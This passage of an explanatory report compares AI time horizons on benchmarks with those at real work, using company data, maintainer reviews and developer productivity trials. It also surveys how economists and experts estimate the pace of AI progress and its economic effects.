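If AI can handle tasks at work only a tenth as long as on benchmarks, and both horizons double every four months, work trails benchmarks by about 13 months, because a tenfold gap takes 3.32 doublings to close. That delay stays the same however long the trend continues. If horizons at work start at a tenth of the benchmark horizon but double only every six months, the delay starts at about 13 months and grows by four months a year.

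| | Benchmark horizon | Work horizon, constant discount | Work horizon, slower slope | Delay with slower slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 hours | 1 hour | 1 hour | 13 months |
| After 1 year | 80 hours | 8 hours | 4 hours | 17 months |
| After 2 years | 640 hours | 64 hours | 16 hours | 21 months |
| After 3 years | 5,120 hours | 512 hours | 64 hours | 25 months |

Measuring the gap only at the start wouldn't distinguish these two cases. After a year the work horizons differ by a factor of two, which is less than the uncertainty in many published horizons, so it could take several years of data to tell which case is true.

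Some evidence favours a constant discount, meaning that time horizons are shorter on real work than on benchmarks but grow at the same rate. In their original paper, Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy. AI models did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict, but they improved at similar rates on the more and less messy ones. Horizons on tasks where the AI operates a computer by looking at the screen are far shorter than METR's main ones, but Epoch AI notes that they have grown about as fast, doubling roughly twice a year. However, these are all benchmark tasks, and even the messiest in METR's suite were tidier than many real projects, so horizons could still be growing more slowly on real work.

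### The companies' own records

AI companies can measure how often their agents succeed at tasks that staff need done. OpenAI published *Research acceleration* (2026) in September and an update, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, in November.

For the September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether coding agents had fulfilled researchers' requests. It sorted the requests by the estimated time a person would need. The update reports large gains over seven months.

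| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates varied widely by type of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) gives further rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

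In September, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Saying that a system can do such tasks gives little information about how reliably it does them. It could complete some tasks that take a few days and still fail most that take one day, so the claim is consistent with a success rate of 35% a month later on tasks of four to eight hours.

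Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant acceleration of AI research from end to end, but it found that some parts of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. Google also published a model card for Gemini 4 Argon, which describes the model and its test results and includes data on how Google's staff use AI. Naam used this data, together with OpenAI's, for his comparison.

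### Naam's comparison

Naam compared the companies' internal 80% horizons with the METR horizons he had estimated from Epoch's index. For matched models, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The horizons in AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, were 111 and 114 times as long as the internal ones.

These ratios are much smaller than the 133 and 177 he gets by comparing the same companies with the frontier of September 2026. That frontier is the best model from any company, so the larger ratios partly reflect the difference between that model and the ones the companies' staff were using. If the internal horizons are the same in both comparisons, the matched benchmark horizons are a little over six hours, compared with 26.7 hours for the frontier.

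The smaller ratios also fit other evidence better. Faisal's report put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about 40 hours. If that is a 50% horizon, and 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter, Astra's 80% horizon would be 7 to 10 hours. With a four-month doubling time, the formula for a constant discount gives a delay of about 20 months for a factor of 33 and about 21 months for a factor of 41.

### Whether the two horizons measure the same thing

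A gap this large could come from messy work, but also from differences in how METR and the companies measure a horizon.

First, METR and OpenAI may be counting different people's time. METR times skilled people who are new to a project. OpenAI's September report uses the estimated time a human would take, which might mean a researcher who already knows the company's code. The ratio stays at 33 if OpenAI's estimates are for a newcomer. If they are for an experienced insider, the 5- to 18-fold difference that Kwa and colleagues found between newcomers and maintainers would reduce the ratio to about 2 to 7.

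The mix of tasks differs too. METR runs every model on the same suite, but OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate. They may delegate work they expect agents to do well, which raises the success rate, or delegate harder tasks as the agents improve, which lowers it. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs and 25% of tasks that involve code for running finished models. If the tasks are split evenly, the overall success rate is 52%. If the second kind grows to three quarters of the tasks, the overall rate falls to about 39%, even though the agents are no worse at either kind. OpenAI warns that its figures may partly reflect changes in what staff delegate, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

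Human help also affects the comparison. METR's agents work alone, but in OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If agents succeeded at 60% of such tasks but had help with half of those, they completed 30% unaided. The November figures are for tasks that agents completed on their own, so comparing them with the September success rates could make progress look slower than it was.

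Finally, success has different meanings. METR's software checks a result against a fixed standard, while the AI judge infers from the record of a session whether the researcher got what they needed. OpenAI excluded sessions with uncertain outcomes from its September figures. If 40 out of 100 sessions clearly succeeded, 40 clearly failed and 20 were uncertain, the reported success rate would be 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%.

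Real requests can also be impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to make an idea work when the idea is wrong, whereas a good benchmark contains only tasks that somebody could complete. Impossible requests lower an 80% horizon far more than a 50% one. The example model from the section on time horizons has a 50% horizon of 128 minutes and an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. If 15% of requests of every length are impossible, the model has to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon falls to about 5 minutes, while its 50% horizon falls only to about 85. If more than 20% are impossible, the model has no 80% horizon, because it would fall short of 80% even if it completed every possible request.

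In reply to his critics, Naam lists several objections, including impossible tasks and the possibility that the Epoch index may not be the best basis for estimating METR horizons. He is probably right that the tasks AI handles reliably are much shorter at work than on benchmarks, since the companies' own figures show frequent failures on tasks of a few hours. But the factor of 33 also reflects differences in measurement, which could account for a large part of it.

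### Whether the gap is growing

Most of these differences would affect only the measured level of AI ability, not the pace of progress, if they stayed the same over time. Naam's argument that benchmarks also exaggerate the pace is based on the slow growth of OpenAI's internal 80% horizon from June to October.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. It assumes that the tasks in each range cluster around the geometric mean of its endpoints, which is 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones. A METR-style curve through each month's two success rates then gives the following horizons.

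| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% horizon hardly moves, which is consistent with Naam's claim. But the 50% horizon more than doubles, at a rate not much slower than the benchmark trend. So whether OpenAI's agents seem to be keeping up with the benchmarks depends heavily on the success rate one requires.

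The 80% figures in this check are also fragile, because both success rates come from tasks much longer than 16 minutes. If agents had succeeded at 30% of the longest tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would be steeper and the 80% horizon would be 36 minutes instead of 16, even though the agents had done worse. The 50% horizon would change only from 133 to 144 minutes. Success rates on short tasks would give a much better estimate of the 80% horizon.

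Another comparison uses log-odds, which don't require an 80% horizon. On OpenAI's tasks, the log-odds of success rose by 1.05 for the shorter range and 1.28 for the longer one in seven months, or about 1.8 and 2.2 a year. OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. On Epoch's curves, a 16.4-point gain adds about 1.3 to the log-odds on WeirdML and 3.5 on ARC-AGI. The agents' yearly improvement at real research tasks falls between those two figures.

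These calculations don't support the idea that progress on real work has almost stopped, but they can't rule out a slower rate. They cover a single company, and any change in the mix of tasks would distort them.

The evidence from other companies is mixed. According to thezvi, METR concluded that AI systems doing AI research had probably caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If so, these systems were becoming more useful for real work, not only better at benchmarks. By contrast, Google's safety report found no significant acceleration of the company's research as a whole. Agents can get better at many separate tasks without speeding up a project that is waiting for something else, such as computing power or a decision about what to try next.

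### The same work under two tests

Putting the same work through both an automatic test and human review makes it easier to tell how much automatic scoring exaggerates. The tasks, models and harness are identical, so only the definition of success differs.

In *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation* (2025), METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. Its solutions passed the projects' own tests about 38% of the time, but METR judged that none was ready to use as submitted. Even the passing solutions had problems such as missing documentation, too few new tests, or code that was hard to maintain. METR estimated that fixing a passing solution would take 20 to 30 minutes, about a third of the time an experienced developer would need for the whole task.

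A score of 38% therefore overstates how often the model finished the job. Its solutions could still save developers time, which a score of 0% doesn't reflect. If a task takes a developer 75 minutes and fixing the model's solution takes 25, the developer could save 50 minutes, minus the time spent reviewing the solution.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a larger study. Four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, reviewed 296 AI agents' solutions to SWE-bench Verified tasks. METR found that they would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's automatic tests.

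That estimate allows for maintainers being strict or inconsistent. The maintainers also reviewed the original human solutions, which the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. METR therefore divides the approval rate for AI solutions by 68%. If maintainers approved 34% of the AI solutions that pass the tests, the adjusted rate would be 34/68, or 50%.

Maintainers' approval rates were about 24 percentage points lower than the benchmark scores and rose about 10 points a year more slowly. METR regards the evidence for the slower rise as only suggestive. Approval rates can also rise more slowly than benchmark scores even when passing solutions remain just as likely to be acceptable. For example, if maintainers always accept half of the passing solutions, a rise in the benchmark score from 40% to 80% raises the approval rate only from 20% to 40%.

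The agents also had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a change after a maintainer's comments, so METR doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write acceptable code. Automatic scoring can underrate agents as well as overrate them. OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found many tests that rejected correct solutions.

Outside software benchmarks, METR's trial of the expenditure horizon shows a similar effect. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to speed up the training of a small language model, but The Decoder reports that the gains turned out to be random noise when METR checked them. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the AI systems' ideas could in principle be added to it, though many weren't very original.

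### Developers who thought they were faster

Benchmarks leave out much of what matters at work, but *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), by Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues at METR, gives a reason for caution about relying instead on the judgment of people who use AI every day. In their trial, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in large software projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided whether the developers could use AI on each task.

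Before the trial, the developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed the reduction had been 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when they could use AI. Economists and AI researchers also wrongly predicted that AI would save time, with both groups forecasting savings of nearly 40%.

The slowdown applies only to early-2025 tools and to developers who already knew their projects well. AI might have helped newcomers more, and later tools were much better. The developers' mistaken impression is a broader warning, because they had just done the work and were still wrong about whether AI had helped them. Personal impressions of pace could be wrong in either direction. If the next tools had cut the true time from 119 to 80 minutes and the developers had then judged it correctly, they would have noticed no improvement, because they already thought the work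 took 80 minutes.

The same caution applies when AI companies ask their own staff. In OpenAI's survey, researchers said they would give up a median of 30% of their team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to keep advanced coding agents for three months. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up 62% from September. This shows that researchers value the agents highly, and they may well be right to. But the developers METR studied also thought well of tools that were slowing them down, so neither opinions nor usage can show how much faster the work is going.

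METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, and described the results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). Developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New participants took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Taken at face value, these results mean that AI went from clearly slowing the returning developers down to probably speeding them up.

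METR considers these estimates unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. This probably made AI look less useful than it was. For example, if AI would halve the time for five of a developer's ten equally long tasks and make no difference to the rest, the average saving would be 25%. If the developer held back three of the tasks on which AI helps, the average saving on the remaining seven would be 14%.

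Time spent on a task was also hard to measure when developers ran several agents at once. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how much more.

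## How economists turn task lists into estimates of pace and output

A time saving on programming tasks affects the whole economy only in proportion to how much paid work it covers. Economists estimate that proportion from task exposure, the share of work tasks that AI could do or speed up, and multiply it by the likely cost savings to estimate the effect on output.

### Rating tasks as exposed

Most of these studies start from O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that describes occupations and nearly 19,000 of their tasks. Raters then judge the tasks one by one.

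Tyna Eloundou and colleagues first published the best-known ratings for language models in 2023. They rated a task as directly exposed if ChatGPT or a similar model could cut the time it takes by at least half. A second category covered tasks where saving that much time would require extra software built around the model. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of the measure that counts these tasks as half exposed.

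Suppose a bookkeeper divides her time equally among 20 tasks. Four are directly exposed to AI, six would be exposed only with extra software, and ten are not exposed. Her job's exposure is 20% if only the four count, 35% if the six are added at half weight, and 50% if they are added at full weight. None of these figures means that AI can do that share of her job, because she still has to work on a task that AI lets her finish in half the time.

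Epoch AI reviewed such measures and found that many don't distinguish between doing a task and speeding it up, and that different measures agree little about which occupations are most exposed. Estimates also depend heavily on whether researchers assess whole occupations or the tasks within them. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne asked AI researchers which of 70 occupations computers could fully take over, extended the answers to other occupations, and put about half of American jobs at high risk. In 2016, Melanie Arntz and colleagues reworked the analysis to look at tasks within occupations and put the share at 9% across the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

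Apart from surveys that ask experts for dates, these methods also don't estimate when tasks will be automated. They rank tasks by how exposed they are to automation, usually by the AI systems available at the time of the rating. Repeating the ratings a few years later wouldn't necessarily show how fast AI had improved, because raters who had used AI daily in the meantime might mark more tasks as exposed even if the models hadn't changed.

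Exposure isn't a forecast of job losses either. Karger and colleagues asked economists which occupations would grow by 2030 and found no relationship between the economists' answers and Eloundou and colleagues' exposure ratings.

### Acemoglu's estimate

The most widely discussed calculation of this kind is by the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a result about how savings in one part of an economy add up:

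gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

If firms save 15% on tasks that make up a tenth of their costs, they save 1.5% overall. Total factor productivity, the amount an economy produces from a given quantity of labour and capital, then rises by about 1.5%.

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, sets out the numbers Acemoglu used. Tasks that account for about 20% of American wages are exposed to language models, as rated by Eloundou and colleagues. About 23% of exposed tasks would be worth automating at current costs, so AI affects 0.20 × 0.23, or 4.6%, of tasks. AI cuts labour costs on those tasks by around 30%, and labour is about half of their total cost, so their total cost falls by about 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives an overall cost saving of 0.69%.

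The draft of April 2024 put the gain at no more than 0.71% over ten years, as Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) reports. That is about 0.07 percentage points a year. (Erdil gets 0.8% with the same inputs, because he converts a 15% fall in cost into a 17.6% rise in output per dollar.)

Three of these inputs reflect the technology at one time, while the fourth, labour's share of the cost, describes the economy. The exposure ratings reflect what people thought ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do in 2023. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, not language models, in which Maja Svanberg and colleagues asked where AI systems that interpret images would be cheaper than staff. The 30% saving on labour costs draws on early evidence of how much AI helped people with particular tasks.

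The formula multiplies its inputs, so moderate changes to several of them combine into a large change in the result. The first row below is Acemoglu's case, and the others are invented.

| Tasks exposed | Share of those worth automating | Cost saving | Gain over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 15% | 0.7% |
| 40% | 23% | 15% | 1.4% |
| 20% | 100% | 15% | 3% |
| 40% | 50% | 30% | 6% |

Other economists have reached much higher figures from the same exposure ratings. Karger and colleagues cite an estimate by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel of 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year, 7 to 19 times Acemoglu's figure. The two sides disagree about how many of the tasks firms will find it profitable to automate and how much automating them will save.

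The ten years are an assumption too, because the formula doesn't determine how long firms will take to automate the 4.6% of tasks. If they finished in five years, the yearly gain would be twice as large for those five years and zero afterwards, unless AI had become useful for other tasks by then. The yearly estimate is a total gain divided by an assumed number of years, so it doesn't measure how fast AI is improving.

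Acemoglu thought that even this modest figure might be too high, because much of the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn and have a clear measure of success. Some of the later gains would have to come from tasks in which the right decision depends on many details of the situation and AI has no objective measure of success to learn from. This resembles the concern that benchmarks overrate AI because their tasks are easy to check.

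### Lists that freeze present abilities

Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, accepts the result as a reasonable estimate for a technology that amounts to better language models. He objects to using it as a forecast of AI over ten years, because by then AI systems should be able to do many tasks they can't do at all today. He expects most of the economic gains to come from those tasks, which a list of what AI can do now leaves out. *contra acemoglu on ai* similarly argues that the paper claims to cover AI's effects on the whole economy but excludes the most important ones from the start.

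Erdil supports his objection with three earlier lists. Frey and Osborne argued in 2013 that computers would be relatively good at problems people could specify precisely, because a programmer had to write rules for every contingency. Deep learning soon produced useful systems without anyone writing or even understanding such rules.

In the late 2010s, many economists thought of AI systems as "prediction machines", after a book of that name. The description fit the systems of 2012 to 2019, which mostly learned from labelled examples to predict a category or a number. It did not prepare people for systems that write essays and computer programs.

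The third list is a table of what AI could and couldn't do, published by the computer scientist Andrew Ng in Harvard Business Review in 2016. Erdil points out that it omits question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics. Somebody who measured progress by AI's performance on the tasks in the table would have missed nearly everything people now argue about.

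This error can be large. Suppose AI can speed up 20 of 100 equally costly tasks and saves 15% of the cost of each, for a total saving of 3%. Ten years later, it saves 30% on those 20 tasks and on 40 new ones. An economist who kept the old list but correctly predicted the larger saving per task would forecast a total of 6%. The true saving would be 18%, two thirds of it from the 40 tasks missing from the list.

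Task lists can also make progress look too fast. Exposure ratings include tasks that AI could speed up only with software nobody has built, and some of that software may turn out to be unprofitable. Erdil's three cases were chosen with hindsight, so they show that lists can fail badly but not how often they do. To estimate how often, one would need a set of past forecasts collected by someone who didn't know which ones came true.

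### Reasoning from the difficulty of the task

For tasks that AI can't yet do, Erdil proposes estimating how hard they are in themselves, using the human brain as proof that a physical system can do them. He thinks four things should be enough to match a person at any mental task:

- computing power of about 10^15 operations a second, his estimate for the brain
- about 10^24 operations for training, which is what a brain at that speed performs in roughly 30 years
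- as much training data as a person takes in over those years
- a learning algorithm as good as the brain's

Erdil says that for most tasks, AI companies already have the first three and lack only the algorithm. Evolution found one, which he calculates could have taken at most 10^45 operations. He estimates that people have so far used between 10^26 and 10^30 operations on AI.

He then assumes that the amount needed to find the algorithm is equally likely to fall within any factor of ten between what people have already used and 10^45. If the total used so far is 10^30 and grows a thousandfold by the end of the decade, it will cover 3 of the remaining 15 factors of ten, which gives a 20% chance of finding the algorithm. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, and gets a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030. He adds that the true chance should be significantly higher, since companies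 can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

This method can assign a chance to abilities that no current system has, but the result depends almost entirely on the ends of the range. With the same thousandfold growth, the chance before halving would be 16% if people had used only 10^26 operations so far, and 50% if evolution's search had needed at most 10^36. No experiment has narrowed the range, and new test results would hardly change the estimate. Forecasters can check an extrapolated benchmark score within months, but they could test few of this calculation's predictions before 2030.

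Erdil's rough rule is that AI should first master tasks for which it has plenty of data and evolution has not given people an especially efficient algorithm. He therefore expects scientific reasoning to be easier to automate than work that depends on perception and movement. Eloundou and colleagues treated scientific skill as a sign that a task would resist language models, so the two approaches make opposite predictions about scientific reasoning.

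Economists can defend the shorter list because anyone can see which ratings and savings went into Acemoglu's figure and replace outdated ones, as Aghion and Bunel did with some of his choices. Slow adoption also limits how much new abilities can matter over ten years. If an ability arrives in the seventh year and firms need five years to make use of it, most of its effect falls outside the forecast. Erdil also accepts that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. His objection is strongest for long forecasts and for abilities that current systems lack completely.

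### Why the last tasks count for more

Economists also have reason to pay attention to what AI can't do, even if they don't doubt its progress, because many tasks depend on each other. A company that designs a medicine in an afternoon still can't sell it until clinical trials are done, and faster design doesn't shorten the trials.

If a project's tasks all have to be done, the speed-up of the whole is:

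speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of working time that goes to tasks AI can do, and s is how many times faster AI does them. Suppose those tasks make up 90% of the working time and AI does them instantly. The remaining 10% still takes as long as before, so the project finishes ten times as fast. If AI does its part ten times faster instead of instantly, the project finishes only 5.3 times as fast.

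| Share of working time automated | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

Raising the share of work automated from 50% to 90%, a gain of 40 percentage points, makes the project up to five times faster. Going from 90% to 99% adds only 9 points but speeds the project up by another factor of ten. Someone who counts solved tasks will therefore see rapid progress early on, when output has hardly changed, and slow progress later, when output is rising steeply.

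The remaining failures are therefore important for output, but they should be measured by the share of all working time they take up. That share might have fallen from 50% to 10% while a list of the latest system's failures, like the one in the twenty-task example, showed no change.

*Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) builds this idea into a model of the whole economy. In the model, either machines or people can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. The tasks are complements, meaning that more of one can't easily make up for too little of another. Even unlimited output from some tasks therefore leaves total output limited by the rest, so Jones and Tonetti call the slow tasks weak links.

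Machines have improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than people, so an economy gains by moving tasks from people to machines. Jones and Tonetti first used the model to calculate what would have happened if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950 while machines kept improving at their historical rate. Essentially all of the growth in total factor productivity in American private business between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. This supports Erdil on one point, because it means that growth has depended on machines taking over new tasks, which a fixed list leaves out.

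When Jones and Tonetti ran the model forward, growth accelerated for at least 75 years, but slowly. Output was only 4% higher in 2040, and 19% higher in 2060, than it would have been without the acceleration. These figures aren't comparable with Acemoglu's 0.7%, because Acemoglu estimates AI's total contribution to productivity, while Jones and Tonetti compare the economy with one that keeps growing at its old rate, which already includes the benefits of ordinary automation.

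They also tried different assumptions about the last tasks. In one version machines eventually do everything and growth becomes explosive, and in another people keep a small set of tasks forever. Output per person was very similar in both for the first 75 years. If the model is right, knowing whether AI will ever master the hardest tasks would do little to help forecast the economy of 2050.

Jones and Tonetti call their numbers very preliminary. They asked ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated, and they say the results could change when they improve these estimates. They also set the model's parameters to match past automation, so a technology that took over tasks much faster than tractors and computers did would break the pattern the forecast relies on.

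### Workers' ratings of AI output

Exposure ratings record what somebody thinks AI could do with a task. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026) instead had AI models do the tasks and asked people in the relevant jobs to judge the results. They started with the tasks in O*NET and used GPT-4 to select those on which a language model might cut the time needed by at least 10%, about 63% of the total. GPT-5 then wrote realistic examples of each task, each around 150 words long and with all the information needed to do it.

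The group collected responses from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. The raters, who had at least six months' experience in the occupation, didn't know that the responses came from AI. They scored each one from 1 to 9. A score of 7 means that a manager would accept the response as minimally sufficient without edits, 8 means average quality, and 9 means better than an average worker's. The raters also estimated how long the task would take a person.

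The first results, from March 2026, covered more than 3,000 tasks and 17,000 ratings. On tasks that take people three to four hours, the best models' success rate rose from about 50% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 65% in the third quarter of 2025. Success here means a score of at least 7, and a stricter threshold lowers the rate considerably. For a three-hour task, the group's fitted curves for all the models together give a success rate of about 60% at a threshold of 7, 49% for average quality and 25% for superior quality.

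Success depended little on a task's length. When a task was ten times as long, the log-odds of success were only 0.31 lower, enough to take a 60% success rate down to 52%. In most groups of occupations, Mertens and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship between the two. When they fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, a tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds by 1.08, which would take 60% down to 34%.

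The study's title refers to two ways AI progress could reach workers. With METR's steeper curve, progress is like a crashing wave, and models go from failing nearly all tasks of a certain length to passing nearly all of them within a short time. With a flat curve, progress is like a rising tide, and success improves a little every year on short and long tasks alike. Workers would get more warning before AI takes over their work if the curve is flat.

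The flat slope may partly come from the study's design. The study capped responses at 700 words. A week of work rarely produces so little, so some of the "long" tasks may have been long only because a person would need time to gather information that the prompt already supplied. The task lengths are also raters' estimates, and random errors in them would make the curve look flatter than it is. Mertens and colleagues think the main reason may be that METR's tasks have more definite right answers.

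### A short doubling time with modest gains

AI progress looks extremely fast when the MIT data are used to calculate a time horizon like METR's, which is the length of task that models complete at a given success rate. For the best models, that length doubled every 3.8 months. Over the same period, success rates on tasks of a given length rose by only 8 to 11 percentage points a year.

Both figures describe the same improvement. A flat curve only has to rise slightly to cross the 50% line at a much longer task:

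doubling time in months = 12 × 0.301 × drop in log-odds per tenfold length / yearly gain in log-odds

The 0.301 is the base-10 logarithm of 2. Suppose the log-odds of success rise by 0.5 a year. The horizon then doubles every 2.2 months with the MIT slope of 0.31, and every 7.8 months with METR's slope of 1.08. The gain in success is the same in both cases, but someone comparing the doubling times would think AI was improving more than three times as fast on the MIT tasks. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report the change in success rates.

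### Extending the line to 95%

The rise from 50% to 65% took 15 months. Estimates of when the best models will reach 95% depend on what one assumes will stay constant.

If success keeps rising by 15 percentage points every 15 months, it will reach 95% in another 30 months, in early 2028. If the log-odds of success keep rising at a constant rate instead, they gain 0.62 every 15 months. The models reached log-odds of 0.62 in 2025, and a 95% success rate corresponds to 2.94. Gaining the remaining 2.33 would take 56 months, until about mid-2030.

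| Success rate | Constant gain in percentage points | Constant gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | late 2026 | early 2027 |
| 90% | autumn 2027 | autumn 2028 |
| 95% | early 2028 | about mid-2030 |
| 99% | mid-2028 | 2033 |

The two lines are only a few months apart at 80% but about five years apart at 99%. The straight line can't hold past the summer of 2028, when it would pass 100%. The log-odds line never reaches 100%, but two points aren't enough to show that progress will follow it. Mertens and colleagues use log-odds in their own projection, in which most of the tasks reach 80% to 95% by 2029. They call this an upper bound because it assumes that AI keeps improving at its recent pace, while growth in computing power may slow.

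Different verdicts from raters on a few responses in every hundred can also move the projected date of 95% success by more than a year. The group has since revised the study with data up to July 2026, bringing it to 60,845 ratings of 6,648 tasks. In the revision, success on tasks of an hour and a half rises from 60% to above 70%, the projection is 88% to 97% by 2030, and the doubling time is 2.7 months. If the rise again took 15 months, a final value of 70% would put 95% success in mid-2031 on the log-odds line, while a final value of 72% would put it in spring 2030.

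A 95% success rate on these tasks also doesn't mean that AI could do 95% of the work. Mertens and colleagues warn that occupations that are hard to survey may also be hard to automate, that firms may struggle to give a model all the information the study's prompts contained, and that installing a system can cost more than it saves. Erdil's objection also applies, because GPT-4 chose the tasks. Any that it wrongly classified as too hard for language models are missing, so the study can't show newer models learning to do them.

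### Whether economists and AI specialists disagree about AI

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that when economists forecast a small effect from AI and AI researchers forecast a huge one, the main reason is that the economists expect AI to improve more slowly. Karger and colleagues tested this idea by asking separately about AI's abilities and their economic effects.

A survey conducted between October 2025 and February 2026 covered 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 38 forecasters with outstanding records, and 401 members of the public. Everyone received descriptions of three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of those that take five days. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental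 and physical tasks. An ability counted only if AI could perform the task as cheaply and reliably as people.

The economists in this survey were not noticeably more sceptical about the pace of AI than the AI specialists. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. In both groups, the middle half of respondents gave the slow scenario between about 17% and 60%. The middle half of economists gave the rapid scenario between 7% and 20%, and the middle half of AI specialists gave it between 5% and 20%.

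The groups differed more about what rapid progress would do to the economy. The median economist expected American output to grow by 3.5% a year in the late 2040s if the rapid scenario came true, and the median AI specialist expected 5.3%. Both figures are far below the roughly 30% that some writers on AI have discussed. Economists who expected modest growth most often wrote that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly, and compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers.

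Karger and colleagues also calculated how much each kind of disagreement contributed to the differences between individual forecasts. Among economists, disagreement about the economic effects of very capable AI contributed more than disagreement about how likely such AI was. As a rough illustration, suppose growth is 3.5% if the rapid scenario happens and 2.5% otherwise. A quarter of the economists gave that scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Raising the probability from 6.7% to 20% increases expected growth by 0.13 percentage points. Keeping the probability at 14% but replacing the economists' 3.5% growth forecast with the AI specialists' 5.3% increases it by 0.25 points.

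The survey can't fully separate the two kinds of disagreement, because its scenarios describe AI in 2030 while the largest differences in expected growth concern the late 2040s. Two people who both assume the rapid scenario may still disagree about how much AI will improve in the following 20 years, and the calculation would count that as a disagreement about economics. There is less room for this in the years up to 2030, and the two groups' growth forecasts for those years in the rapid scenario were much closer, at 3.3% and 3.7%.

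## Asking experts, forecasters and the public for the pace

People who follow AI can also estimate its pace from experience instead of test scores. Robin Hanson, an economist, worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993. In 2012, after attending a conference in his old field, the use of probability in AI, he guessed in *AI Progress Estimate* that the field had covered 5–10% of the distance to human-level ability in twenty years, without noticeably speeding up. A few colleagues who had been in the field that long roughly agreed.

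Hanson's figure is an estimate of fractional progress, the share of the distance to human-level ability that experts say their field covered in a past period. A simple formula turns it into a forecast:

years still to go = years observed / share covered − years observed

A field that covered 10% of the distance in 20 years needs 200 years in total at that pace, so it has 180 to go. If it covered only 5%, it needs 400 years and has 380 to go.

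### Why two surveys gave 372 and 36 years

Over the next five years, Hanson asked other experts he met the same question. Melanie Mitchell estimated that analogical reasoning had come 5% of the way to human level. Murray Shanahan estimated 10% for knowledge representation, Claire Cardie 20% for language processing, and Wendy Hall less than 1% for computer-assisted training. Boi Faltings replied that programs for solving constraint problems had passed human level twenty years earlier.

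AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers, extrapolated about 15 of these answers in *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI). The median estimate was 372 years from 2020. An answer of 5% given in 2012 produces this figure, because 5% progress in 20 years implies 400 years in total, of which 20 had passed by 2012 and another 8 by 2020.

In 2016, AI Impacts had also asked machine-learning researchers how long they had worked in their area and how much of the distance it had covered in that time. The same arithmetic, applied to 107 answers, gave a median of only 36 years from 2020. For example, if a researcher had worked for 10 years and answered 20%, the whole distance would take 50 years, leaving 40 in 2016 and 36 in 2020.

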